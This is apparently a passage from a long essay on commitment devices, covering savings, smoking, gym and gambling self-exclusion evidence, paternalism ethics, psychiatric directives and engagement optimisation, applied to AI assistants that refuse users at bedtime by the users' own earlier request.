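Two of the best-known trials took place at a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin offered 710 of the bank's clients an account that they couldn't draw on until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account, so clients got only the restriction and a goal in return for giving up access to their money. Of the 710, 202 (28 per cent) opened an account.

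After a year, savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among people offered the account, including those who turned it down, than in the control group. The difference averaged 411 pesos (about $8) per person. The trial also supports the theory behind the account, because women whose answers to hypothetical questions showed a preference reversal were more likely to open one. The result for men was similar but not statistically significant.

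Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) worked with the same bank to help smokers quit. Smokers could deposit money for six months and then take a urine test for nicotine. If they passed, they got the money back, and if they failed, the bank gave it to charity. Eleven per cent of those who received the offer signed up. People who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely than a control group to pass the test at six months.

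Smokers knew the date of that test and could pass it by stopping for a few days. The better evidence comes from a surprise test at twelve months, when no money was at stake. The difference was then between 3.4 and 5.7 percentage points, depending on how the researchers counted people who didn't take the test. That is more than a third of the control group's rate. Karlan was president of stickK.com, which offers commitment contracts online, and Zinman advised it, but these ties leave little room for bias in reading the results of a surprise urine test.

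However, 66 per cent of the smokers who signed up failed the first test. Out of every hundred people who received the offer, about eleven signed up and seven of them lost their deposits. About three more of the hundred passed than would have without the offer. Some of those who failed may still have benefited, since several said they had spent less on cigarettes.

John (2015), in *When Commitment Fails*, looked more closely at people who fail to keep their commitments. She surveyed 913 low-income people near two branches of another bank on Mindanao and offered half of them an account with regular instalments. Clients chose a penalty, payable to charity, for missing instalments. Only 27 per cent opened the account, but the offer raised savings by an average of 585 pesos per person. A quarter of the sample was instead offered an account that restricted withdrawals but didn't require deposits.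 Of this group, 42 per cent opened the account, but the group's average savings rose by only 148 pesos.

The account with instalments was more effective, yet 55 per cent of its clients defaulted and paid a penalty of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. Bad luck is unlikely to explain most of this. Illness or lost work would have interrupted savers at various points, but almost everyone either completed the plan or stopped right after the opening deposit. Also, 80 per cent had chosen the smallest penalty the bank allowed. John concludes that they probably knew they needed a push but underestimated how hard it had to be. The user in the earlier example made the same mistake when she set a fine of 1, watched anyway and paid it.

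John found similar failures in the earlier trials that the averages had hidden. Half the clients who opened the first bank's locked account never added to it, and only 6 of the 62 who chose to save a set amount reached it within a year. The smokers who failed the test had deposited 277 pesos on average, compared with 1,080 for those who passed. Larger deposits may have helped people quit, or more determined people may have deposited more.

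These results are a reason for an assistant to use refusals rather than fees. If the user gets round a refusal by opening the streaming app herself, she loses some sleep, as she would have without the rule, but if a fee is too small to stop her, she loses the money as well. A refusal is more like the locked account, which mainly hurts people who turn out to need the money in it.

### Why few people sign up, and why some shouldn't

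Carrera and colleagues cite later work in which Laibson predicts that few people will want commitment devices. One reason is that many don't expect to need them. The gym members whose β was 0.55 believed on average that it was 0.84. A user who made the same mistake wouldn't ask for a rule, because she would expect the episode to be worth 6 − 0.84 × 8 = −0.7 to her on Thursday. It would actually be worth +1.6 to her then.

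People who foresee their lapses may still want to keep their options open, and may not be willing to pay much to be bound. After several weeks of transcribing, Augenblick and colleagues let participants raise the chance that their earlier decisions would count. When this was free, 59 per cent accepted, mostly those whose choices had shown present bias, but demand disappeared when they had to pay. Giving an assistant an instruction is free, so more users may do that than would open a locked account.

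Accepting a commitment device isn't necessarily good, because people also accept devices they don't need. Carrera and colleagues offered 1,248 gym members a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym at least 8, 12 or 16 times in four weeks. The conditional option never pays more, so it should appeal only to someone who wants an incentive to go. It was chosen by 64 per cent of people when the target was 8 visits, 49 per cent when it was 12 and 32 per cent when it was 16.

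The researchers then offered the same people the reverse, $80 only if they went fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27 and 34 per cent accepted, though it is hard to see why a gym member would pay to be kept away. In a later version of the paper, Carrera and colleagues report that about half the people who chose a contract to go more also chose one to go less. They can't all have been using both contracts for self-control. The researchers think that many people misjudge what such offers are worth to them, and they ruled out the simpler explanation that participants had misread the question.

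Some participants learned how often they had visited the gym in the past and that members tend to overestimate their future visits. They became more aware of their present bias and less willing to sign a contract to go more. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the contracts mainly attracted people who understood their own weakness, but it makes sense if participants realised that they would probably miss the target and lose the $80. Similarly, John found that people who understood their present bias were less likely to open her account and less likely to default if they did.

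The contracts did raise attendance, by 3.5 visits over the four weeks among people randomly assigned the conditional payment for 12 visits. But Carrera and colleagues estimate that those who chose a contract were worse off on average, by $8 for the 8-visit contract, $19 for the 12-visit one and $11 for the 16-visit one. Some missed the target and forfeited the payment. Others put off going and then crammed in more visits at the end than were worth the trouble. A small reward for every visit, offered to everyone, would have raised attendance as much and done more good. These welfare estimates depend on the researchers' model of present bias, but the finding that contracts to go less were popular does not depend on it.

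Some broken plans don't need a commitment device. In an experiment on effort by Gibson and co-authors, present bias alone couldn't explain why people reversed their decisions. The results also fit optimism, and the researchers suggest that telling people about their own past choices can reduce procrastination. If the user keeps starting episodes at 11.30 because she thinks they will be over by midnight, the assistant can help by telling her when the last five ended.

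The assistant could do something similar on Monday, before it accepts her instruction. It could show her how many late episodes she has watched in the past month and how she has slept, then ask how often she expects to want an exception. If she still asks it to refuse her, she is less likely to have accepted the rule by mistake.

### Limits on phones and AI assistants

Limits on screen time are closer to the user's case than savings accounts are. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song let some smartphone users set limits on their own future screen time, and their use fell substantially. In standard theory, a person without self-control problems has no reason to restrict herself, so the economists took this result as evidence that such problems account for a good part of social media use. They also found that people were only partly aware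 of their self-control problems.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) reports a trial in which people stopped using AI assistants altogether. The 625 participants were Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. About half gave up AI assistants for fourteen days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 addresses of AI services.

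The researchers set these limits by assigning the number of days at random. They paid people $80 for completing the fourteen days and admitted only those who had said they would give up AI for $40 a week. The trial therefore measures the effect of going without AI, not the effect of holding people to their own plans.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group. People in the fourteen-day group also met others in person more often and worked about as much as before. The trial found no significant effect on their emotional state or wider well-being. Two weeks after the block ended, they were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations, and felt more competent and more in control of their lives. They reported using AI less than the one-day group did, but ChatGPT's records showed no reliable difference.

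The fall in loneliness was small, and Zhao and colleagues had planned the trial to detect effects three times as large. A fifth of participants also dropped out before the final survey, more of them from the one-day group, though the result remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Nineteen per cent of those who finished the fourteen-day version had used an AI assistant at some point despite the block and the $80. A user who has asked her assistant to refuse her, and who loses no money by cheating, would probably get around the refusal at least as often.

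Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. So a user who asks an assistant to hold her to her bedtime may not ask a housemate, who could have looked after the remote control and kept her company.

### Commitment and flexibility

Suppose the refusal works and the user has no other way to watch. The refusal makes her worse off when her morning turns out to be free, and also on evenings when watching is worth more than usual. Let the episode be worth 10 instead of 6 with probability q, perhaps because her sister is staying the night and wants to watch it with her. The harm from tiredness is still 8, and β is still 0.6.

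Without a rule, she watches on both kinds of night. By Monday's valuation, a strict refusal still saves her 1.2 on an ordinary night, but it costs her 0.6 × (10 − 8) = 1.2 on a special one. On average, it is worth

1.2 × (1 − q) − 1.2 × q = 1.2 × (1 − 2q),

which is positive only if q is below one half. The break-even point doesn't depend on β, which multiplies the gain and the loss alike, as long as she would give in without the rule. It does depend on how good the special nights are. If they were worth 14, each refusal on such a night would cost her 3.6, and the ban would be worth having only if q were below one quarter.

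The economists Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos studied this trade-off for people who want both commitment and flexibility in their saving. According to John's summary of their result, the best contract requires a minimum amount of saving in each period and lets people adjust how much they save above it as their needs change.

A similar rule for bedtimes might allow one late night a week, which the user could take whenever she liked. But if she is tempted every night, she will use it on the first night. Using it then on an ordinary episode is worth +1.2 to her at the time. Saving it for a special night later in the week is worth at most 0.6 × (10 − 8) = 1.2, and less if that night may never come. The rule would limit the harm to one night a week, but she would rarely have the late night when her sister was there. It would work better if she had to name the night in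 advance.

A delay can separate ordinary nights from special ones without the assistant judging her reasons. If the wait is long enough, she drops an ordinary request, as in the earlier example of a midnight start. If waiting reduces the pleasure of a special episode by 0.5, she still values it at 0.6 × (9.5 − 8) = +0.9, so she waits for it. She loses 0.3 from the delay on each special night, compared with 1.2 from a refusal.

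The difficulty is how long the wait must be. She drops an ordinary request once the weight she gives the pleasure falls from 1 to below 0.8, because at 0.8 the pleasure counts for 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, the same as the tiredness. Just over half of the full drop to 0.6 is enough. Imai and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Augenblick in which a delay of a few hours reduced present bias substantially. Half an hour may be too short, but the tiredness from an episode that starts at 2.30 a.m. is far greater than 8.

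She could require three hours' notice, so that the assistant starts an episode at 11.30 p.m. only if she asks by 8.30. This works for a visit from her sister, which she knows about in advance, but not when a good reason comes up at 10.

An exception clause releases people from a plan when they provide evidence, rather than when enough time has passed. The locked account at the first Philippine bank let clients withdraw their money early if they brought a hospital bill, a relative's death certificate or official proof that they were moving away. Ashraf and colleagues report that nobody had used the clause after six months. It evidently didn't become a loophole, but six months is too short to show whether it covered the emergencies people have.

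An assistant would have weaker evidence than a death certificate. Suppose it grants an exception on 80 per cent of special nights but also accepts an excuse on 30 per cent of ordinary ones. The table compares the four arrangements with no rule, judged from Monday. It assumes that the delay is long enough to work and that the user knows of half her special nights by 8.30.

| Arrangement | Average value if q = 0.2 | Average value if q = 0.6 | Worth having if q is below |
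|---|---|---|---|
| Strict refusal | +0.72 | −0.24 | 0.50 |
| Delay | +0.90 | +0.30 | 0.80 |
| Three hours' notice | +0.84 | +0.12 | 0.67 |
| Exception clause | +0.62 | +0.19 | 0.78 |

The exception clause does better than a strict refusal only if q is above about 0.27. When special nights are rarer than that, it lets the user stay up on too many ordinary nights. A user who seldom has a good reason to stay up would therefore do better with a strict rule or with exceptions that are hard to claim. The delay does best at both values of q, but it depends most on how quickly the temptation fades, which nobody has measured for television at bedtime.

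All these figures use Monday's valuation, and the user has to guess q in advance. If she watches late every Thursday and regrets it one time in ten, q is 0.9 and none of the four arrangements is worth having.

### A trial that would settle it

*Beliefs about Choice Reversals* (Coutts and Toussaert, 2025) describes a planned experiment with much of what such a trial would need. Participants decide how much work to do a week later and say how likely they are to choose each possible amount when the day comes. They can pay a penny to remove an option from next week's menu. On a second menu, which starts empty, they can pay a penny for each option they add after the first. The experiment can therefore identify who wants to be bound, who wants flexibility and who will pay for both.

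Asking for probabilities also avoids a mistake in earlier studies, which asked people only for their best guess. Someone's best guess may be that she will do the work she planned, even though she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she will do less. If she then does less, she was unsure about herself rather than naive.

A trial with AI assistants could begin in the same way. Users would make a plan, such as a bedtime, and estimate how often they would break it and how often they would have good reason to. They would then choose between a reminder, a delay and a refusal, each at a small price. The researchers could also offer a reward for staying up late, to see how many people, like some gym members, accept whatever they are offered.

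The researchers would then randomly decide which of the users who asked for a refusal got one and which got only a reminder or a delay. Users would have agreed to this in advance. Comparing people who chose a refusal with people who didn't would be misleading, because the two groups would differ in how tempted they were. Zhao and colleagues assigned limits at random without letting people choose them, while in the savings trials people chose their limits and only the offer was randomised.

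The researchers should measure sleep as well as episodes watched, since a user can watch on another device. Follow-up questions like those proposed earlier for identifying lapses would also give a direct estimate of q. The researchers should keep measuring for several months after the refusals stop, because the smokers' results lasted beyond the contract. If the benefit were as small as the fall in loneliness among ChatGPT users, a simple comparison would need about 1,600 people in each group.

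At the end of the trial, users would see their own results and then decide whether to pay to renew the rule. If those whom the assistant had refused slept better and most of them renewed, it would be hard to deny that being held to the plan had helped them. If they slept better but most gave the rule up, the trial would show that refusals improve sleep, but people would still disagree about whether the refusals had helped these users.

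## When holding someone to a plan becomes paternalism

Suppose a trial found that an assistant's refusals do help people sleep. A user could accept that result and still object, at 11.30 p.m. on Thursday, that the assistant is being paternalistic because her bedtime is none of its business. That objection is easy to understand when an assistant imposes its own idea of a good life on her, but it is less clear that it applies when she wrote the rule herself.

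### What counts as paternalism

In *Paternalism*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gerald Dworkin gives three conditions for one person to treat another paternalistically. She must interfere with his liberty or autonomy, do so without his consent, and do so only because she believes it will make him better off or promote his interests or values. Omissions can count, so an assistant might meet the definition just by not starting an episode of a show.

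Gerald Dworkin finds interference the hardest condition for paternalism to pin down. He imagines a father who doubts that one of his children can handle money, and so leaves it to a sibling to spend on that child's behalf. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say what liberty he has lost. An assistant that won't start an episode is in a similar position as long as the user can open the streaming app herself, but it plainly interferes if it has locked the television.

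The user gave her consent on Monday and withdrew it on Thursday. If consent ends when someone withdraws it, as it does at the dentist, the assistant is refusing without her consent. But if people can consent in advance to being refused despite their later objections, her consent on Monday still applies. The definition of paternalism doesn't settle which view is right.

When a user has told her assistant not to play anything after an early bedtime, it might refuse her later request because she told it to or because it thinks early nights are good for her. We could test which by considering a rule the assistant thinks is unwise, such as playing nothing before 1 a.m. so that she keeps working to finish her novel. If it would enforce the early bedtime but not the late one, it is choosing between her instructions by its own view of her good. If it would enforce both, its reason is her instruction,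 and by Gerald Dworkin's definition the refusal isn't paternalistic. It may still be wrong, because she has withdrawn her consent.

Philosophers also distinguish soft paternalism from hard. John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to cross a damaged bridge when nobody can warn him in a language he understands. A soft paternalist would stop him long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him cross if he chose to. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he knew. The philosopher Joel Feinberg rejected hard paternalism. According to *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, he thought the harm people do to themselves could justify a criminal prohibition only if their conduct was not substantially voluntary.

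A soft paternalist would let the assistant remind the user of the rule she made on Monday and ask whether she means to break it. If she said yes, the assistant would have to comply, unless temptation had made her request less than voluntary. Present bias with a β of 0.6 hardly does that, since she knows the consequences of watching the episode and nobody is pressing her to watch. But Feinberg's test of voluntariness applies to Monday's rule too. If someone pressed her into making it, the rule is less voluntary than her request to break it.

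### Whose plan it is

Suppose the user never gave an instruction, but the assistant has noticed that she usually stops watching by eleven and complains on Fridays when she doesn't. If it locks the television because of that pattern, it meets all three conditions for paternalism, because she has never consented. Gerald Dworkin distinguishes weak paternalists, who interfere only with poor means to a person's own ends, from strong paternalists, who also overrule the ends. To claim to be a weak paternalist, the assistant would have to know that late evenings aren't among her ends, and her behaviour can't show that.

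The assistant can do better by asking her than by acting on its guess. It could ask, for example, whether she would like it to refuse her after eleven. If she agrees, the plan becomes one she has stated. But her agreement may be weak evidence that she wants the rule, since many gym members accepted contracts to exercise less when researchers offered them. An assistant that proposes a rule should make it easy to decline and should not treat silence as agreement.

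The plan may also come from someone other than the user. If the company sets an eleven o'clock limit on every account because it thinks users need sleep, that is ordinary paternalism. A defender could borrow an argument Gerald Dworkin describes for seat-belt laws, that people who know they neglect the future would reasonably agree to the restriction. But the user in the running example actually agreed to her limit, which is a stronger basis than a guess that she would agree. If the company instead wants to save on computing costs, or a partner wants the house quiet, the limit isn't for her good, so it isn't paternalistic and is harder to defend.

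### Psychiatric directives

Some people with severe episodic mental illness ask in advance for treatment that they expect to refuse. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a study of stakeholders' views in Germany, describes directives that a patient and her treatment team draw up while she is well. She and a member of the team both sign the directive, in which she consents to involuntary admission or treatment in a future crisis. She can revoke it while she is well, but not in the circumstances for which she wrote it. Dutch law explicitly provides for these directives. German law doesn't, although it makes other advance directives binding in mental healthcare.

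It is difficult to decide when the directive should take effect. Early treatment can prevent a good deal of harm, but early in an episode the patient may still be capable of deciding about her treatment, so clinicians who act then may be overruling a competent refusal. Some proposals would allow this. Others would have clinicians act on the level of risk, or put the patient's long-term values ahead of those she holds when ill.

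Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) surveyed people with bipolar disorder for *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*. Of 932 respondents, 77 per cent favoured self-binding directives, 13 per cent were undecided and 10 per cent were against them. The researchers analysed the reasons that 565 of them gave. Among the supporters in this group, 89 per cent said that illness distorts their thinking. One wrote, "I don't want anyone to listen to me when I am unwell". Another already gives staff permission to detain them if necessary, and feels that they regain power by doing so.

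The survey probably overstates support. Only 5.6 per cent of the people on a charity's mailing list completed it, and the question opened with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea. But supporters were more likely than opponents to have first-hand experience of compulsion. Among respondents who gave reasons, 36 per cent of supporters had experienced detention, compared with 25 per cent of opponents.

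Forty per cent of opponents thought their judgement was still valid when they were unwell. One enjoyed being manic, got a lot done, and expected a psychiatrist to press for treating those episodes as well as the depressive ones. Others feared that they would change their minds while well and forget to update the document, or that an old guess would limit what a doctor could do. The United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities goes further and calls for the abolition of all involuntary treatment. It also supports advance planning, and the two positions are hard to reconcile when someone's plan requests involuntary treatment.

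Most supporters of these directives justify them by a marked change in the signer's ability to decide. The user undergoes no such change between Monday and Thursday, so we can infer little from their support about whether an assistant should hold her to a bedtime. The gambler who wants his savings at two in the morning is closer to the cases these directives cover, though gambling law has a separate method for binding people.

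### Gambling self-exclusion

In Great Britain, people can ask every licensed online gambling company to turn them away by registering once with Gamstop, a free service. They choose a minimum term of six months, one year or five years, and cannot end it early for any reason. After that, the exclusion continues for up to seven more years unless they telephone to cancel it, and they then have to wait at least 24 hours for it to end.

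The duty to refuse falls on the companies. Under the Gambling Commission's *3.5.3*, a condition of their licences, they must take all reasonable steps to keep an excluded customer from gambling. They must close the customer's accounts, return any money in them, and remove the customer from marketing lists within two days. A company that fails can lose its licence.

The rules make it much easier to enter self-exclusion than to leave it. Under the Gambling Commission's *3.5.4*, a code of good practice, companies should let customers exclude themselves immediately, after confirming that they understand what they are doing. Schelling's suggestion that people should ratify a hasty contract several times would defeat the purpose here, because a gambler who has to wait may change his mind. A customer who wants to return doesn't have to give a reason, and the company doesn't have to judge whether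 returning is wise.

Gamstop (2026) reports that 614,738 people were on its self-exclusion register in July 2026, more than half of them for five years. During that summer's World Cup, registrations typically fell while England were playing and rose afterwards, especially on the next working day. This fits the idea that people bind themselves when they are calm, though some may have been reacting to their losses.

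The evidence that self-exclusion works is encouraging but weak. In an evaluation by the polling company Ipsos, described in SBC News' *GAMSTOP scores 75% success rate amid changing UK landscape* (2025), 75 per cent of users said they had stopped gambling online after registering, and almost half said they had stopped gambling altogether. These are self-reports and don't show how many would have stopped anyway. People often register after a disaster, when many would cut down for a while without help.

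Evasion is common. SBC News' *Gamstop finds nearly one-tenth of self-excluded gamblers use black market* (2025) reports that around 8 per cent of users have bet with unlicensed operators, and that some websites advertise themselves as "non-Gamstop" casinos. Sweden has a similar register called Spelpaus. *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling* (Håkansson and Komzia, 2023) surveyed 1,505 Swedish gamblers, of whom 135 had excluded themselves. Of those 135, 49 per cent had gambled during the exclusion, compared with 38 per cent in a 2020 survey of a somewhat different group. Not all of this was evasion, because some had bought lottery tickets or gambled in other ways that the register doesn't cover. But those who gambled during the exclusion were more likely to have a gambling problem, so the register seems to work least well for the people who most need it.

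Some users value the strictness of Spelpaus, Sweden's self-exclusion service for gambling. For *Exploring the Users' Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder*, Tjernberg, Helgesson and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen people who had used it. One man was glad that "you can't just change your mind". A woman warned that the service can give a false sense of security, because foreign sites remain open. An assistant that refuses to start an episode could do the same if the user can still open the streaming app on their phone.

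### Conditions for a valid rule

British gambling law can hold a competent adult to a self-exclusion for five years after he fills in an online form, while many countries hesitate to let patients agree in advance to treatment they may later refuse. This is probably because a betting site only refuses to serve the customer and returns his money, whereas a hospital may detain and medicate a patient who is struggling to leave. An assistant therefore needs fewer safeguards to withhold an episode than to lock a television. It needs even more safeguards to keep a gambler from his own savings, which gambling law never does.

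The table compares the safeguards in the two institutions with those that a bedtime rule might have.

| Condition | Psychiatric directive | Gambling self-exclusion | Bedtime rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence at signing | A clinician signs too | The customer confirms that they understand, and Gamstop checks their identity | The assistant explains what it will do and checks that it is dealing with the user |
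| Scope and trigger | Treatment the patient has agreed to, in a crisis she has described | Licensed online gambling, from registration | Starting episodes after 11 p.m. on weeknights |
| Expiry | Needs regular review, because wishes change | Continues after the minimum term until the customer cancels | Ends after a month unless the user renews it |
| Release | While the patient is well | None during the minimum term | On request before 9 p.m., for any reason |
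| Outside check | The treatment team, and the courts where the law provides | The Gambling Commission | None, unless the company arranges one |

Checking competence can itself be insulting. Gergel and colleagues mention a Louisiana law that requires a clinician to certify a person's capacity to write an advance directive for mental healthcare but not for physical healthcare. An assistant that quizzed users about their state of mind before accepting a bedtime would be worse. For a low-stakes rule, the assistant only needs to tell the user exactly what will happen on Thursday and let her confirm it the next day.

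A user's bedtime is easier to apply than a psychiatric directive because the assistant only has to check the time. It doesn't have to judge whether she is ill, tired or tempted. If she had asked it to refuse her "when I'm not myself", it would have to make the kind of judgement that has hindered the use of psychiatric directives.

Gambling exclusions continue by default because a forgotten exclusion does little harm, while returning to gambling too early can ruin someone. Gamstop offers a five-year term that renews automatically up to four times, and users can switch off the renewal only in the last six months of each term. Someone who chose this at 25 and never switched it off would still be bound by a minimum term just before turning 50. A forgotten bedtime rule would more often annoy someone than protect them, so it should end by default.

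Banks offer a gentler arrangement. Customers can block gambling payments on a card and lift the block whenever they like, but most banks then wait 48 or 72 hours before payments go through (Gamstop, 2024). An assistant could treat a gambler's savings the same way, so that he keeps control of his money but can't get at it the night he asks for it.

### Urgent need

A gambling exclusion can do without exceptions because nobody urgently needs to place a bet. But an assistant may control transport, messages or money, which a user can need urgently, so the restrictions it enforces need exceptions. For example, a user who told it never to book taxis after midnight might later be stranded and need one.

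Suppose that wrongly refusing her in an emergency is 100 times as bad as booking a taxi she could have done without. If p is the probability that she is telling the truth, the assistant should book the taxi whenever 100p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above about 1 per cent. It should therefore believe her even if 98 out of 100 such claims are excuses. Some false claims will get through, and a user who spends too much on taxis will soon learn that they do. The exception is still worth making, and the assistant should tell her so when she makes the rule.

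The gambler's case is harder because he could lose all his savings if the assistant believes a false claim that he needs the money. If wrongly releasing the money and wrongly withholding it are equally bad, the assistant should release it only if his claim is more likely true than false. But it can often meet the need without giving him the cash, for example by paying the hospital or hotel directly.

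### Plans made under pressure

Gamstop prohibits people from registering anyone else without legal authority, and banks won't let a customer block a relative's card without a power of attorney. An assistant should likewise take a binding instruction only from the person it will bind. This prevents someone from directly imposing a rule on a partner, but not from pressuring the partner into giving the instruction.

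The pressure to commit to a plan varies in strength. Tjernberg and colleagues interviewed a man who wanted debt relief and had to exclude himself from gambling for a year to apply for it. That is a strong incentive, but he could still refuse, and the people who decide on debt relief have a fair reason to ask for it. One respondent to the bipolar survey had "very controlling" relatives and was afraid of being committed to a plan forever. Someone in that position may sign a plan that is the opposite of what they want.

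An assistant can ask the user, at a time when she is probably alone, whose idea the rule was and whether anyone will check on her, but it can't rely on her answers. It is safer to let her lift a rule privately, without telling the partner she named as her monitor. This makes the monitoring less effective, because it works through shame, but a user who is afraid of her partner risks more harm from being reported than another user does from staying up late.

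An employer may set rules for its own software, and the assistant should describe them as the employer's. But if a manager requires an employee to tell her personal AI assistant never to show her job adverts, that rule serves the employer, and the assistant should drop it the first time she asks. A long commitment that can't be ended early is especially dangerous when other people have pressured the user into it. Someone pushed into a gambling exclusion loses only the chance to gamble, but the same kind of commitment could trap someone whose assistant controls her money or her contacts.

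### Sunstein's choice engines

In the cases so far, the user has asked for the restriction. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Brave New World?*, defends AI that helps people resist present bias even when they haven't asked for a restriction. He calls such systems "choice engines". A person describes her circumstances and tastes, and the system recommends good options for her, perhaps labelled Good, Better and Best.

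Sunstein mainly argues that measures aimed at everyone often miss the people they are meant for. Calorie labels seem to affect people with good self-control more than people without it. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks have the same fault, and the average person in one large sample would have paid about a dollar not to see them. An AI that knew its users could leave those with good self-control alone and concentrate on those who lack it.

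Choice engines can be more or less paternalistic. In Sunstein's example of pension plans, a moderately paternalistic one might ask "are you sure you want to?" or require several clicks before a worker could choose a plan with high fees. A highly paternalistic one would forbid the plan. Sunstein favors a high degree of freedom of choice, but as a presumption that large enough losses to people's future selves could outweigh.

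His evidence of such losses comes largely from cars. In one study he cites, buyers would pay only 16 to 39 cents more for a car to save a dollar in discounted future fuel costs. Sunstein admits that other studies find buyers quite attentive to fuel costs. Inattention could also explain the result, and in that case clearer information might be enough. He also concedes that if a person is a series of selves, neglecting next year's self may not be a mistake. He simply assumes that rational people add up their well-being over their whole lives.

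He also warns that a choice engine may know too little about its user, that it may have biases of its own, and that its makers may want to exploit her. To illustrate the last risk, he asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car, and it supplied ten techniques along with some remarks about ethics. In the abstract of *Liberal AI* (2026), he adds that illiberal AI already exists, and he calls for legal safeguards.

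The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to that later paper, argues that the danger remains even if the engine works perfectly and the user can always opt out. Somebody has to decide which of her choices reflect biases and which reflect preferences, and in practice the engine will. As she follows its advice, her tastes move towards what it assumes about her, and she gets less practice in judging for herself. The essay cites a study in which school students with ChatGPT did 48 per cent better on practice work and 17 per cent worse in a later exam without it. This shows that help can get in the way of learning, but it is weak evidence that people will lose the ability to make everyday choices, such as which car to buy or when to go to bed.

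The charge of paternalism is much stronger when the assistant holds a user to a plan it inferred than to one she stated. A user who writes her own viewing rule decides for herself which of her conflicting wishes to treat as a lapse. If the assistant drafts the rule from her viewing history and she only clicks "accept", she does much less of the deciding.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a Google DeepMind report, leaves open how an assistant should weigh a user's short-term wishes against their long-term well-being. Its account of alignment concerns assistants that unduly favour one party, such as the developer, over another, such as the user, so it helps little when both wishes belong to the same user. The later OpenAI and Anthropic documents give a partial answer, which is that the assistant should raise the user's plan and then defer to the user. This approach is close to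 soft paternalism, and it offers little to someone who has asked for more than a reminder.

### Where each view draws the line

People who think an assistant should follow the user's present request can still accept Gamstop, because it is an institution built for gamblers who want to bind themselves, with published terms and a regulator. They can also accept a psychiatric directive if the patient has lost the capacity to decide. In their view, an assistant becomes paternalistic when it refuses a competent user something she is asking for now, even if she wrote the rule herself.

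People who think an assistant should hold a user to an earlier plan don't regard a refusal as paternalism if the user made the rule freely, it covers the situation, and it hasn't expired. They would object if the assistant enforced a plan it had inferred, or refused to help when the user had asked only for a reminder. Many would also want a way out in emergencies, as Schelling did.

On the view that a person's selves have separate claims, consent given on Monday still counts on Thursday because a person changes so little in three days. It counts for much less after 25 years of automatic renewals. But this view also permits some interference that the others would forbid. Under Parfit's argument about serious harm to a later self, the assistant could protect her pension even if she had never asked it to.

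People who would let a plan stand until the user gives a reason think the assistant may ask what has changed, if she told it to. It goes too far when it starts to grade her answers. Gambling self-exclusion law is an uncomfortable example for them because it doesn't consider reasons. A customer can't end the exclusion early, whatever the reason, and doesn't have to give one to gamble again after the term ends.

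All four could agree that an assistant shouldn't enforce a bedtime that it only guessed the user wanted, or one that a partner forced on the user. They disagree about a competent adult who freely asked to be refused, faces an ordinary temptation, and now objects. Gambling law holds him to his earlier request for at least six months. Ronald Dworkin would presumably let him change his mind, since he is still competent.

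## When the assistant's maker profits from one side

A company that runs an assistant may earn more from one of the user's two requests than from the other. A streaming company that sells advertisements earns more when she stays up. A company that sells a sleep app earns more when she makes a plan on Monday and keeps paying for help with it. A company that charges a flat monthly fee for a general assistant earns the same on Thursday whether or not she stays up, but it needs her to renew.

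The profit motive can therefore favour either the present request or the earlier plan. A company that chose for the money could still give a respectable reason: the user's autonomy if the assistant starts the episode, or her own earlier instruction if it refuses.

### How longer sessions can leave people worse off

Engagement optimisation means designing or training a system so that people use it longer or more often. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that it can harm people even if the company only wants to make them happy. The company can see how long people stay but not how much they benefit, so it treats a longer session as a sign of a happier user. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the company to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips while the guest who emptied it hopes the host will take it away.

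Their model divides the user into an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2", and measures her welfare by system 2's preferences. After each episode, system 2 still wants more with probability q. The episode also hooks system 1 with probability p, and when it does, she watches the next one without considering whether to stop. An episode that system 2 wants is worth v on average, and watching any episode takes time that would be worth W elsewhere.

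A session has two parts. While system 2 is interested, she watches 1/(1 − q) episodes on average and gains v − W from each. After that she stays only as long as system 1 is hooked, which adds p/(1 − p) episodes on average, and she loses W on each. Altogether,

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

Suppose W is 1, v is 2 and q is 0.5, so she wants two episodes. The table shows what happens as the company makes the series harder to stop watching.

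| Chance that an episode hooks her (p) | Episodes watched | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.67 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

At 0.7 she would watch 4.3 episodes and be worse off than if she had never started. System 2 foresees this, so she goes "cold turkey" and stops opening the app. Until then, the company sees its figures improve at every step. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the company can change only p, the value that produces the longest sessions leaves her with no benefit.

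Better programmes can lengthen sessions too. If p is 0 and q rises to 0.75, she watches four episodes because she wants four, and her benefit is 4. The company sees the same number of episodes as in the fourth row of the table, where she gains nothing.

Removing everything that keeps people watching would also be a mistake, since a cliffhanger can make a series more enjoyable as well as harder to stop. Suppose v rises by 0.2 for every 0.1 that p rises. Her benefit is then highest when p is 0.5, where she watches three episodes and gains 3. Her sessions are longest when p is about 0.84, where she watches more than seven episodes and gains nothing.

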